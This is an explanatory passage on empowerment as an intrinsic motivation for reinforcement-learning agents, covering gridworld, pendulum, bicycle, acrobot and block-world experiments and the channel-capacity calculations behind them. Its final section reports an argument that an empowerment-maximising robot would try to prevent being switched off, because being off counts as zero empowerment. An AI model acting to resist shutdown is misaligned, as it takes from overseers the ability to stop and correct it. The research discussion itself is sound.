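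They also tested the idea on an empty five-by-five grid, with γ set to 0.95. Such a grid can have up to 5²⁵ deterministic policies (about 3 × 10¹⁷), too many to list. So for each starting cell they drew 500 random reward functions, found the occupancy that did best on each, and calculated the channel capacity of this collection. The result is a lower bound on the cell's empowerment, because the sample may miss useful policies. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of these values, and it went to the centre of the grid and stayed there. From the centre, the best skills together cover all 25 cells.

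### What a doorway saves

A second result by Ji and colleagues expresses empowerment as time saved. Suppose an agent picks a skill at random and follows it until the random stopping time. If it doesn't end in a particular target state, it returns to the start and tries again with another random skill. The average number of attempts it needs is one divided by the probability that a single attempt ends at the target. An agent that commits to a suitable skill will usually need fewer attempts.

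If T(g) is the expected number of attempts to hit the target g with random skills, and T(g | z) is the expected number when the agent uses skill z every time, then

E(s) = max over sets of skills of the average of [log₂ T(g) − log₂ T(g | z)]

The average runs over skills and the states they lead to. For example, if eight skills reliably lead to eight different places, an agent that picks skills at random needs eight attempts on average to reach a given place, while an agent that uses the right skill needs one. This reduction corresponds to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, because each bit halves the number of attempts.

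The formula counts separate attempts that all begin in the same state. Ji and colleagues therefore also analyse a variant in which the agent continues from wherever it stopped and chooses a new skill there. In that variant, they measure empowerment by the reduction in temporal distance, which reflects how long it takes to get from one state to another.

These results suggest why doorways are valuable. An agent standing between two rooms can choose which one to enter, and that choice greatly affects how soon it reaches any given place in either, whereas an agent deep inside one room will stay there for the next few steps whatever it does. But the formula holds for every state, and it doesn't prove that doorways always have high empowerment. The evidence that doorways have high empowerment comes from experiments on two eight-by-eight grids. In each, internal walls leave a narrow opening, in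 the centre of one grid and in a corner of the other.

| Position of the opening | Most empowered places, γ = 0.5 | Most empowered places, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | The opening | The opening |
| Corner | The middle of each side | The opening |

With γ at 0.5, the agent stops after one step on average, so a room beyond a distant opening matters little. With γ at 0.95, it has time to cross from one side to the other. The corner opening is more informative than the central one because it is far from the middle of the grid. When the opening is in the centre, a preference for doorways and a preference for the middle lead to the same cell. The variant with one continuous journey also gives high values to the openings in both grids.

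Two small grids can't show how general the effect is. The two-room example above has the same pattern with a fixed horizon, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the random stopping time. There must be enough cells to reach on both sides of the gap. A gap that led only to a cupboard would add one or two cells to the agent's options, and the walls beside it might remove more than that.

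### Going to fetch a key

Another experiment by Ji and colleagues separates the centre of the reachable futures from the centre of physical space. The grid is again five cells by five, but the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway and needs a key to enter the areas on either side. The key is at the top of the hallway, where the agent can pick it up or put it down. As before, the agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of empowerment, this time with γ at 0.99.

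The agent goes up the hallway, picks up the key, comes back to the middle cell of the grid and stays there. It could have gone straight to the middle cell, which is halfway between its starting position and the key. But being there with the key is a different state, in which the agent can enter the areas on either side at once instead of first going to the top of the hallway and back.

The agent fetches the key because having it changes which places the agent can reach and how soon. The experiment gives no reward for the key itself. If the key opened nothing, carrying it would not bring more cells within reach, and the agent would not have this reason to take it back to the middle.

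The physical centre and the reachable centre also differ when moving in one direction is harder than moving in the other. Clements gives the example of skiers, who stay high on the mountain until they know where they want to go, because going down too early means a long climb back up. A point halfway down the slope may be nearer to everything on a map, but a skier there can easily reach only the lower half, while a skier at the top can easily reach the whole slope.

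### Short horizons and local peaks

An agent can only take account of what it could reach within its horizon, the number of steps it calculates ahead. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, provided that no wall blocks its first move. In the centre of a three-by-three room, for example, the agent can reach five cells, including its own, just as it could in the open. With a horizon of two steps, its empowerment is higher in the field, where it can reach 13 cells, than in the room, where it can reach only 9.

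The horizon also affects whether a greedy agent gets stuck at a local peak, a state whose neighbours are all worse. Suppose one room in the two-room example is enlarged to nine cells by nine, with the doorway still halfway along the wall. An agent with a horizon of three steps can reach 22 cells from the middle of the small room and 25 from the middle of the large one. If it is in the middle of the small room, it stays there, because it could reach at most 21 cells from any neighbouring cell.

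The agent leaves the small room if it looks one step further ahead. With a horizon of four, the number of reachable cells rises from 27 in the middle of the small room to 28 and then 29 on the way to the doorway, 31 in the doorway, and 41 near the middle of the large room. The number never falls along this route, so the greedy rule leads the agent all the way to the middle of the large room.

An agent that maximises a discounted sum of empowerment can also cross the dip without a longer horizon. With a horizon of three and γ at 0.95, its discounted total from the next state onwards would be 89.2 if it stayed in the small room and 91.6 if it moved to the large one, so it moves. But this doesn't work if the agent's model of the world leaves out the large room, because the agent then can't predict the empowerment it would gain there.

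Longer horizons also require far more computation. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Impoverished Empowerment*, tried to reduce this by searching in stages. Their agent examined every short sequence of moves, kept the few that contributed most to its control, extended only those, and repeated the process. It could look 15 steps ahead in three stages of five, keeping 16 sequences after each stage. With four possible moves, it examined 33,792 sequences instead of more than a billion. The method finds useful plans, but Anthony and colleagues gave up using it to calculate how empowered each state is, so it doesn't tell the agent which position to prefer.

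In the same experiments, a little noise made the agent treat rooms as distinct options. In a world with four rooms, the agent could keep only four action sequences, each four steps long. Without noise, it had no reason to choose one for each room. When each move had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, outcomes that were far apart counted for more than neighbouring ones. In the examples presented, the agent then kept sequences that led through the doorways into separate rooms.

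### When every place is equally good

A longer horizon can help an agent find better positions, but in a closed world a long enough horizon removes its preference for any position. Salge and colleagues consider the ten-by-ten maze with a horizon of 100 steps. The agent then has time to leave any dead end and reach any other cell, so every cell, whether a dead end or a junction, has the same empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

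This effect is already starting to appear at ten steps. The gap between the most and least empowered cells is 2.12 bits at two steps, 2.06 at five, 1.91 at ten and zero at 100.

This is the all-powerful version of the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The all-knowing version is the agent from the previous section whose sensors record every action it has taken. Salge and colleagues attribute both cases to a mismatch between the number of action sequences and the number of possible sensor readings. If there are far more sequences than readings, the agent may be able to produce every reading from every state. If there are far more readings than sequences, each sequence may produce its own reading. In either case, empowerment reaches its upper limit everywhere. In the myths, the gods get involved in the Trojan War through figures with limited knowledge and power. An empowerment-maximising agent needs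 similar limits to prefer one place to another, and in 2013 the right level for them was an open research question.

When the stopping time is random, an agent benefits from being near its possible destinations, even if it could eventually reach any of them. This is why the doorways still stand out in the grids of Ji and colleagues when γ is 0.95. The advantage of being nearby shrinks as γ approaches 1, because travel time matters less. If the agent can go anywhere and stay there, the values of all states approach the same limit.

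With a long enough horizon, empowerment is the same everywhere only if the agent can always get back to where it was. Suppose the maze had a trapdoor to a cellar of ten cells with no way out. The agent could reach 110 cells from anywhere in the maze, which is 6.78 bits, but only ten from the cellar, which is 3.32 bits. It would still avoid the trapdoor, but would have no reason to prefer one position in the maze over another.

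## Balancing and control in physical systems

An empowerment-maximising agent in a maze can stop in the best cell it finds, but in a physical system it often has to keep acting to stay where it is, because of gravity and momentum. Even so, simulated agents whose only task is to raise their empowerment will swing a pendulum up from its resting position and hold it upright.

The upright position offers more control because small pushes have larger effects there. Suppose a motor applies a steady torque of 0.1 newton metres to a frictionless pendulum with a one-kilogram weight on a one-metre rod. That is about 1% of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The table shows how far the pendulum ends up from where it started, calculated from its equation of motion.

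| Length of push | Starting from hanging | Starting from upright |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 1 second | 1.2° | 6.1° |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.6° | 31° |

A push makes a hanging pendulum swing only slightly, because gravity pulls it back. The same push moves an upright pendulum much further, because gravity pulls it further over. Pushing the other way moves the pendulum equally far in the opposite direction. After 1.5 seconds, the positions produced by the two pushes are about 1° apart if the pendulum started hanging and more than 60° apart if it started upright. An agent that could only tell angles apart to within a few degrees would therefore distinguish one outcome for the hanging pendulum and two for the upright one.

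An empowerment-maximising agent can choose between keeping a pendulum upright and making it fall only while the pendulum is near its balance point. It therefore keeps correcting small deviations, and the falls it could cause count towards its empowerment even though it never causes them.

### Pendulum, bicycle and acrobot

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment maximisation on three simulated systems that control engineers use as benchmarks. Klyubin and colleagues had studied pole balancing in 2008 by dividing the possible angles and speeds into separate cells, whereas Jung and colleagues kept them continuous. Their agent knew the equations of motion and used the greedy rule. They added random noise to the predicted outcomes because without it the calculation would not have distinguished good states from bad ones.

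| System | Actions at each step | Horizon (steps) | Action sequences | Variance of added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 3 | 125 | 0.01 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 3 | 125 | 0.001 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 5 | 243 | 0.01 |

The pendulum's motor can exert at most 5 newton metres, about half of what it would take to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up enough energy to raise it. Each action lasts 0.2 seconds, and the agent looks less than a second ahead. The agent still swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for an agent with an explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright as fast as possible, and the two agents behaved almost identically. The agent with the goal had to work out the value of states across the whole range of angles and speeds, while the empowerment-maximising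 agent only needed to know how the pendulum would move from states near its current one.

A greedy agent can swing a pendulum up without getting stuck at a local peak in empowerment. Salge and colleagues explain that a moving pendulum can't keep both its position and its speed, so sometimes every state it can enter next has less empowerment than its current one. The agent picks the best of these states, and for the pendulum, they happen to lead to better ones. In 2013 nobody knew which systems have this property.

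The bicycle travels at 10 kilometres per hour and falls over if nobody steers it. The rider can shift the centre of mass 2 centimetres to either side, turn the handlebar either way, or do nothing. Jung and colleagues tested 143 combinations of initial lean and roll speed. The agent stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starting conditions, and in many of the others no rider could have prevented the fall. The result depends partly on how the simulation treats falling. Once the bicycle leans more than 12°, it counts as fallen and no action has any further effect, so the agent's empowerment is zero. This rule is reasonable for a bicycle, but it makes falling the worst possible outcome for the agent.

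The acrobot resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can only bend at the hips. The agent has to swing it up into a handstand and keep it there. It could apply full torque in either direction, but these two actions are too coarse to hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a "balance" action from a conventional controller designed for that position. That controller could not have swung the acrobot up from hanging. The agent swung it up, began using the balance action near the top and held the handstand.

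The extra balance action may also have made the handstand more attractive. Away from the handstand, this action has the same effect as full torque in one direction or the other, so the agent has at most 2⁵ = 32 different sequences over five steps. Near the handstand, the action has its own effect, so there can be up to 3⁵ = 243.

In another pendulum experiment, the agent started without the equations of motion and had to learn a model from its own movements. Empowerment gave it no reason to try unfamiliar actions, so Jung and colleagues raised the score of actions whose results the model could not yet predict well, up to the highest empowerment possible. The agent got the pendulum close to upright after about 250 moves and settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 moves each.

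For comparison, RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that explores systematically, was given an explicit goal. It needed between 23 and 165 episodes to learn, depending on how finely it divided the states into cells, but eventually did better on that goal than the empowerment-maximising agent. The empowerment-maximising agent's faster learning can't be credited to empowerment alone, because it used a model that generalised from a few examples, while RMAX had to learn about each cell separately.

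### Sensitivity to the agent's actions

A more general explanation comes from Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They assume that the agent's actions are weak, and start from the path that the system would follow if the agent did nothing. They then work out how much a small action at each moment would shift the final state. An early push moves the system slightly off its path, and each later step enlarges or shrinks the deviation. Multiplying these changes together gives the effect of the push on the final state. For weak actions, the effects of all the pushes simply add up:

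Δx = F Δa + noise

Δa lists the agent's actions, Δx is the resulting change in the final state, and the matrix F gives the sensitivity of each part of the final state to each action. The larger these sensitivities are relative to the noise, the greater the number of distinguishable final states the agent can produce. An empowerment-maximising agent with weak actions therefore moves towards states from which the future is most sensitive to its actions.

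Only sensitivity to the agent's own actions counts towards empowerment. Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small disturbances to a system grow, and are positive when the system is chaotic. Tiomkin and colleagues show that one variant of empowerment, with a single action and a very long horizon, leads to a version of these exponents restricted to disturbances that the agent can produce.

In a pendulum simulation, the motor could exert at most 1 newton metre and the horizon was half a second. The agent started by pushing as hard as it could, and the pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds. From then on, the agent needed only a tiny fraction of the available torque. The same method balanced a pole on a cart by moving only the cart. It also worked on a double pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, which is essentially the acrobot. The agent brought both links upright and kept them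 there without the ready-made balance action that Jung and colleagues had added, so its preference for the upright position doesn't depend on that action.

### Why the calculation needs noise

Without noise, sensitivity would not matter, because the agent could distinguish outcomes however close together they were. Its empowerment would be infinite, since it could in principle encode any amount of information in the decimal places of a single push and read it back from the pendulum's exact position.

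In a noiseless simulation with a limited number of actions, empowerment is finite but useless for comparing states. Each of the pendulum's 125 action sequences usually leads to a slightly different state, so nearly every starting position would have an empowerment of log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits. The amount of noise added determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. With too little noise, almost all states still have the maximum empowerment, while too much makes the outcomes of different actions hard to tell apart and brings almost all values close to zero.

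Dividing outcomes into bins limits the resolution, but the bin boundaries can create differences that don't exist in the world. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach positions that round to 1 or 2, while from 1.0 every position it can reach rounds to 1. It therefore appears to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

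An unstable state makes the motor's effects on the pendulum easier to distinguish from noise in the final observation, because the system's movement amplifies those effects but not the noise. It doesn't make them easier to distinguish from random disturbances that push the pendulum in the same way as the motor, because it amplifies those disturbances too. For this reason, Tiomkin and colleagues include observation noise when they compare states.

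Suppose an agent's pushes have a variance of 1 and the disturbances have a variance of 0.1. If the agent observes the result perfectly, it has 1.73 bits of control whether or not the system amplifies pushes. If the observation adds noise with a variance of 1, the agent has 0.47 bits without amplification and 1.67 bits when the system multiplies every push by 10. Further amplification raises this toward a limit of 1.73 bits.

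Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) prove in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* that, in linear systems where every disturbance keeps growing, the agent's control stays finite even with a perfect sensor and an infinitely long horizon. This is because early noise grows enormously by the end, along with the effects of the agent's early pushes.

### The linear-Gaussian channel

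The method of Jung and colleagues estimates how easily the outcomes of different action sequences could be confused, using 200 random samples for each sequence. For the acrobot's 243 sequences, this takes nearly 12 million probability calculations for a single state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, introduced a much faster approximation. It treats the effect of actions on later sensor readings as linear and the noise as Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution:

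S = TA + Z

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is the later reading, Z is the noise, and the matrix T plays the same role as F above.

This calculation also needs a limit on the strength of the actions. Otherwise the agent could overcome any amount of noise by choosing actions further and further apart, and its empowerment would again be infinite. Salge and colleagues limit the average squared size of the actions to a number P, which they call power by analogy with radio transmission.

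A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the channel into independent parts. Each part links one combination of actions to one combination of readings, such as a particular mixture of angle and speed. Its singular value σᵢ is the factor by which it magnifies an action. If the noise in every part has a variance of 1, empowerment is

E = max of ½ log₂(1 + σ₁²P₁) + ½ log₂(1 + σ₂²P₂) + …

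where Pᵢ is the power given to part i, and the powers add up to at most P.

The singular values are squared because power is the average square of an action's size, so a part of the channel that doubles the size of every action quadruples the signal's power. The formulas in the 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Tiomkin and colleagues have σᵢ without the square, but the square follows from the equations just before the survey's formula. The squared form also matches the 2017 paper by Tiomkin and colleagues, which uses the controllability Gramian, a matrix whose eigenvalues correspond to squared singular values. Omitting the square can change the result substantially. With σ = 2 and a power of 1, a single part of the channel carries 1.16 bits, while the printed formula gives 0.79.

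The next step is to divide the power between the parts in the best way. Let gᵢ = σᵢ² be the gain of part i. Adding power to a part brings diminishing returns, because capacity grows only with the logarithm of the power. The best division gives everything to the part with the highest gain until a little more power would do as much good in the next best part, and from then on both receive a share. In symbols,

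Pᵢ = L − 1/gᵢ, or zero if that is negative

where L is the level at which the powers add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The deepest places fill first, and the water reaches the shallower ones only when the level is high enough.

### When a stronger motor changes the preference

The total power can change which of two states has more empowerment. Suppose the two parts of the channel have gains of 4 and 0.1 in state X, and both have a gain of 2 in state Y.

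| Total power | State X: gains 4 and 0.1 | State Y: gains 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 2.68 bits | 3.46 bits |

An agent with little power does better in state X, where it can put all its power into one very responsive part, than in state Y, where the parts are half as responsive. As its power grows, adding more to the strong part of X helps less and less, and the other part is too weak to be worth using until total power exceeds 9.75. In Y, the agent can divide its power equally between two useful parts. The two states are equal at a power of 2, and Y is better above that.

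Salge and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their pendulum. With a weak motor, the hanging position had low empowerment. When they allowed more power, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around it, and the greedy agent left the pendulum hanging. They suggest that an agent with weak actuators has to find positions where small actions have large effects, while a strong one can rest at the bottom because it can reach any position from there. For the one-kilogram pendulum described earlier, a motor with more than 9.81 newton metres of torque could lift it straight to the top without swinging it back and forth first.

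The upright position had high empowerment at every setting shown. The stronger motor gave the hanging position higher empowerment than the states around it, though not the highest overall. That was enough to keep an agent there when the agent looks only one move beyond its horizon.

It is also unclear how well this result would hold for a real motor. The approximation assumes that doubling an action doubles its effect, which becomes less accurate as actions get larger. The limit on average power also allows an occasional very strong push, whereas a real motor has a fixed maximum. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed maximum would be more natural for a robot, but in 2013 they knew of no way to compute the capacity directly under that limit.

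### Dynamics and settings

The upright position is special because gravity magnifies small deviations there, a feature of the pendulum's dynamics that doesn't depend on how empowerment is calculated. Jung and colleagues used random sampling, while Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin and colleagues used linear approximations. The motors and horizons also differed, but in all three cases an agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it. Later agents that used learned estimates of empowerment also settled at unstable balance points.

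Whether an agent reaches a balanced state also depends on the settings. Jung and colleagues chose the noise, time step and horizon for each system by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour. With other time steps and power limits, Salge and colleagues' pendulum swung back and forth indefinitely or stayed at the bottom. The experiments therefore show that suitable settings exist for these systems, but they had to be found by people who already knew which behaviour they wanted.

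A system's dynamics can partly guide the choice of horizon. In the linear systems that Tiomkin and colleagues analysed in 2017, a very short horizon gives the agent almost no control, because its pushes have had no time to take effect. In a stable system, the effects of old pushes fade, so extending the horizon eventually stops helping. In their simulations, empowerment peaked at a particular horizon. Part of the decline beyond that horizon comes from their assumption that sensor noise accumulates over time, so the location of the peak depends partly on the noise model.

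Empowerment matches what engineers want because they usually want to keep a pendulum, a bicycle or an acrobot in a state where it remains controllable, and empowerment rewards the same thing. Jung and colleagues give the counterexample of holding the pendulum at an oblique angle. Their motor was strong enough to hold it still up to about 31° from upright, but an empowerment-maximising agent would bring it back to vertical. They consider the oblique task unnatural unless somebody has a reason to ask for it. Anyone with such a reason would have to give the agent a task reward.

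## Survival, resources and changes to the surroundings

The simulated cyclist in the previous section stayed upright partly because its actions had no effect after a fall, which meant zero empowerment. An empowerment-maximising agent can avoid death for the same reason, without any penalty for dying. The argument makes four assumptions:

1. Once the agent is dead, none of its actions changes what it perceives, so its empowerment is zero.
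2. The agent prefers states with higher empowerment.
3. It can foresee the danger within its horizon.
4. It can act in time to avoid the danger.

In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and describe maximising empowerment as a natural drive to avoid it. But any of the four assumptions can fail, and the drive has limits even when they all hold.

### When death means zero empowerment

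Whether death reduces an agent's empowerment to zero depends on how the designer models death. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that a predator in their maze would affect an agent's empowerment if all actions had the same effect once the predator had eaten the agent. In a video game that sends dead players back to the start, actions still have different effects after death. Dying only moves the agent, and an agent stuck in a dead end might gain empowerment from it.

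An agent also has no reason to stay away from a danger that it fully controls. Suppose an agent on a clifftop can reach eight safe places or jump off, and its sensors distinguish being dead from being in any of those places. Being able to jump adds a ninth outcome and raises the agent's empowerment from 3 bits to 3.17, although an agent that wants to stay empowered won't jump.

Danger outside the agent's control lowers its empowerment. Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. Its empowerment is lower at the edge than in the middle because a gust is more likely to blow it off. If the agent could otherwise choose among eight places, a 20% chance of being blown off whatever it did would reduce its empowerment by 20%, from 3 bits to 2.4.

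An agent can also have zero empowerment while still alive. Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, simulated three agents that share a resource such as food. Each agent is satisfied, needy or dead. In every round it can consume two units or do nothing. A satisfied agent that doesn't consume becomes needy, and a needy agent that doesn't consume dies. If a needy agent finds fewer than two units left, it will die whatever it does, so its empowerment is already zero.

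An empowerment-maximising agent has no reason to prefer one action to another when it expects every sequence of actions to lead to the same end. In one setting, the resource was too scarce for all three agents to survive, and each agent expected the others to consume as much as they could. With a horizon of one step and fewer than seven units of the resource left, the agents became indifferent between living and dying. Longer horizons made this worse, because the agents recognised sooner that their actions could not change the outcome.

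This happens because n-step empowerment depends only on the agent's situation at the end of the horizon. If an agent is certain to die in eight steps and all dead states look the same to it, its ten-step empowerment is zero, even if it has plenty of choices for the next five steps. An agent with a five-step horizon would try to keep those choices open.

After four of the eight rounds, survival at some levels of scarcity was much higher among agents that expected the others to consume sparingly, but by the end there was little difference.

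### Risking death for more options

Guckelsberger and Polani's agents follow the greedy rule, choosing the action with the highest expected empowerment. Under this rule, death is a state that has 0 bits of empowerment, so an agent can choose an action that risks death if the other possible outcomes have high enough empowerment.

Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment and can try to reach a place where it would have 4, with a 10% chance of dying on the way. It goes, because its expected empowerment would be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 bits, which is more than 3. It would accept any risk of death below 25% to increase its options from eight to sixteen.

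In general, an agent with E bits of empowerment will risk death to gain one more bit, which doubles its options, if the chance of death is below 1/(E + 1). That threshold is 50% for an agent with 1 bit and 10% for one with 9 bits, so an agent with fewer options will take greater risks to double them.

The greedy rule and the discounted sum can lead to different choices when a risk is repeated. Suppose the place worth 4 bits carries a 10% chance of death at every step, including the step that takes the agent there. A greedy agent still goes, because it expects 3.6 bits there and 3 in the safe place. It then stays for the same reason, and will probably be dead within seven steps. An agent that sums discounted empowerment with γ at 0.95 gets 60 for staying in the safe place and about 25 for moving to the dangerous one, so it doesn't go.

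### What makes a tool worth having

Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, which the survey attributes to a preference for being prepared. For an empowerment-maximising agent, a corkscrew raises empowerment only if the agent could reach and open a bottle within its horizon and its sensors could detect the difference. The agent in an earlier experiment fetched a key because the key let it reach more places.

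The greedy rule can lead an agent to pick up and use a tool, even though the rule contains no plan for doing so. Suppose an agent is in a narrow corridor with three cells it can move in, then a one-cell gap it can't cross, and many more cells beyond. It is standing next to the gap, where a plank lies on the floor. Picking up the plank takes one step and laying it across the gap takes another. The agent senses only its own position and has a horizon of five steps.

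| Situation | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No plank | 3 | 1.58 |
| Plank on the floor | 6 | 2.58 |
| Plank in the agent's hands | 7 | 2.81 |
| Plank across the gap | 8 | 3.00 |
| Agent standing on the plank | 9 | 3.17 |

Each action brings one more cell within reach, so the agent picks up the plank, lays it down and crosses. The plank has most of its value before the agent touches it, because the agent's calculation already includes action sequences in which it builds the bridge and crosses. Using the plank only saves time, which brings slightly more distant cells within the horizon. With a horizon of one step, picking up the plank would bring no new cell within reach.

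Holding an item gives an agent more empowerment than using it when using it would rule out more outcomes than it makes possible. For example, an agent with one coin at a machine that sells seven drinks can end up with any of the drinks or keep the coin, which makes eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits. If it buys a drink that it can't exchange or do anything with, it has no choices left, so a greedy agent would keep the coin forever.

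Extra items may not increase empowerment. A second plank is useless if the agent can reach only one gap. If the agent can perceive how many items it has and throw one away at each step, a larger stock gives it more possible outcomes, but only until the number of items equals the number of steps in its horizon. In five steps, for example, it can end up with any of six amounts, whether it starts with five items or five hundred.

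A larger stock of a resource can reduce an agent's empowerment. In one of Guckelsberger and Polani's settings, the resource grew fast enough to replace everything that three greedy agents consumed. An agent could let the stock rise by not consuming, but couldn't make the stock fall. As the stock approached its maximum of 12 units, the agent could produce fewer stock levels, so its empowerment fell. With a horizon of more than one step, the agent preferred to consume and keep the stock down. When the resource grew more slowly, a larger stock meant more empowerment.

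### Rebuilding a world of blocks

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) tested whether empowerment could lead an agent to rebuild its surroundings. They used a small three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by Minecraft. On each turn the agent could move in one of four directions, take a block from or place one in any of the six neighbouring locations, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry one block at a time. An agent that walked into a block climbed onto it if there was space above, and an agent with nothing beneath it fell one level per turn. Blocks of earth stayed in place, even in mid-air.

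The agent used the greedy rule with a horizon of 15 steps and had an exact model of its deterministic world. Salge and colleagues counted only the agent's own final location as the outcome, so its empowerment depended on how many locations it could reach. Blocks therefore affected its empowerment only when they helped or hindered its movement.

With twelve actions, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, far too many to check. For each state they wanted to evaluate, Salge and colleagues drew 1,000 random sequences and counted the different locations that these led to. They call this sparse sampling. In a deterministic world, a single successful sequence proves that the agent can reach a location, so the count is never too high. But it can miss locations that few sequences lead to. If a share p of all sequences leads to a location, the chance of finding it with m samples is

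1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With 1,000 samples, the method will almost certainly find a location that one sequence in 100 leads to. The chance falls to 63% if only one sequence in 1,000 leads there, and to less than 10% if only one in 10,000 does.

This bias makes the agent favour places from which it can reach its destinations by many routes, so it is less likely to lose access if something blocks one of them. The agent also responds more to nearby obstacles than to distant ones. Salge and colleagues hadn't planned these effects but considered them useful. The random variation in the estimates also helps the agent leave local peaks.

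### Three bodies, three worlds

In the first experiment, the world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. Salge and colleagues gave the agent one of three bodies and let it act for 1,000 turns.

| Body | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Climbs one block at a time | Digs down, then builds staircases to the upper levels |
| Cannot climb | Stays where it is and leaves the ground almost unchanged |
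| Flies | Digs out the centre and destroys the blocks |

For the flying agent, blocks were only obstacles. Moving down through a block took three turns, because the agent had to take the block, move into the space and destroy the block it was carrying. Moving down into an empty space took one turn. The agent often left the corner blocks in place, because clearing them would have brought too little benefit to justify leaving the middle.

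The agent that couldn't climb couldn't have got out of a hole, so digging would have reduced its options. But its empowerment calculation still included the places it could dig down to, just as the clifftop agent's included the jump. Part of its empowerment therefore came from options it could use only once. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return.

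They also estimated how much empowerment each world would offer an agent with a different body in the same position. The climbing and flying agents each built worlds that suited their own bodies better than the other's. The body that couldn't climb had little empowerment in nearly every world, and even its own world offered more to the other two.

This comparison distinguishes changing the world from moving to a better place in it. An agent that walks to the centre of a maze doesn't help a second agent placed elsewhere. But if an agent builds a staircase, a second agent with a similar body can use it too.

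### Living with lava

The other two experiments added lava, and the agent died if any of the six locations next to it contained lava. A dead agent's moves had no effect, so its empowerment was zero, and Salge and colleagues added no separate penalty for dying.

In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. Nearly all the agents built a bridge straight away, but their behaviour varied much more afterwards. Salge and colleagues give the same explanation as for the plank in the corridor, that picking up the block gave the agent more options and so did putting it down over the lava.

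In the other world, lava started above ground level in one corner and spread every five turns. The agent began in the opposite corner and first moved to the middle, where it dug and placed blocks without much pattern. It paid little attention to the lava until the lava began to cut off enough of its possible routes. The agents then dealt with it in three main ways:

- Most often, the agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Some of these islands were only one block in size, and the agent then did nothing.
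- The next most common solution was to dig a hole, cover it and excavate tunnels underground. The agent's empowerment was very low when it first entered the hole but rose as it dug, and it ended up with more options than an agent on an island.
- Sometimes blocks that the agent had placed earlier happened to form part of a dam. It then completed the barrier with more blocks or a trench and kept a small area of the surface free of lava.

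The starting conditions were the same each time, so these differences came entirely from the random sampling. No agent died in about 50 trials, which is encouraging but still compatible with a death rate of a few per cent. The agent also knew exactly how the lava would spread and what each of its actions would do. Sparse sampling doesn't carry over directly to a world with noise, where an agent that reaches a location once may not be able to reach it reliably.

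Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for touching lava would also have taught an agent to avoid it. They point out that the empowerment calculation that kept the agent away from lava also led it to build bridges and dig tunnels, which would otherwise have needed separate rewards. The structures all improved mobility because the calculation counted only location as an outcome. They suggest that an agent that could also sense the blocks around it might build other things.

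### Whether such agents maintain themselves as organisms do

An organism has to keep acting to stay alive, for example by finding food, so it has a stake in what happens around it. Guckelsberger and Salge ask whether empowerment could give an artificial agent a similar stake. They take their criteria from enactive AI, a framework Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009. The framework requires a system to produce and maintain its own identity, and to regulate its behaviour according to how close it is to ceasing to exist.

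Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an agent can meet its needs for energy and materials only if it can affect its surroundings and perceive the results. An agent with zero empowerment can't do this, so it can't recover without outside help. They propose zero empowerment as an alternative definition of death. A switched-off robot is dead in this sense even if its battery is full, and they infer that a robot maintaining its empowerment would try to prevent being switched off. A robot left off will eventually decay until even outside help can't restore it.

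On this view, an agent that maintains its empowerment also preserves its ability to keep maintaining it. Guckelsberger and Salge compare this circular process to autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for how living systems continually maintain their own organisation. Empowerment can also be low without being zero, so the agent can recognise danger before it is fatal, as on the windy bridge. They conclude that maximising empowerment satisfies both requirements of enactive AI.

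They also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't create the precarious existence that the argument depends on. An agent on an infinite open grid has the same empowerment everywhere and can't lose it, so it has nothing to maintain. The designer or the environment has to make the agent's existence depend on its actions.

Another reason for doubt is that a calculation of empowerment starts by assuming a boundary between the agent and the world, whereas organisms produce their own. Guckelsberger and Salge can't show that an agent would maintain such a boundary, and they note that nobody has a test for this in non-biological systems.

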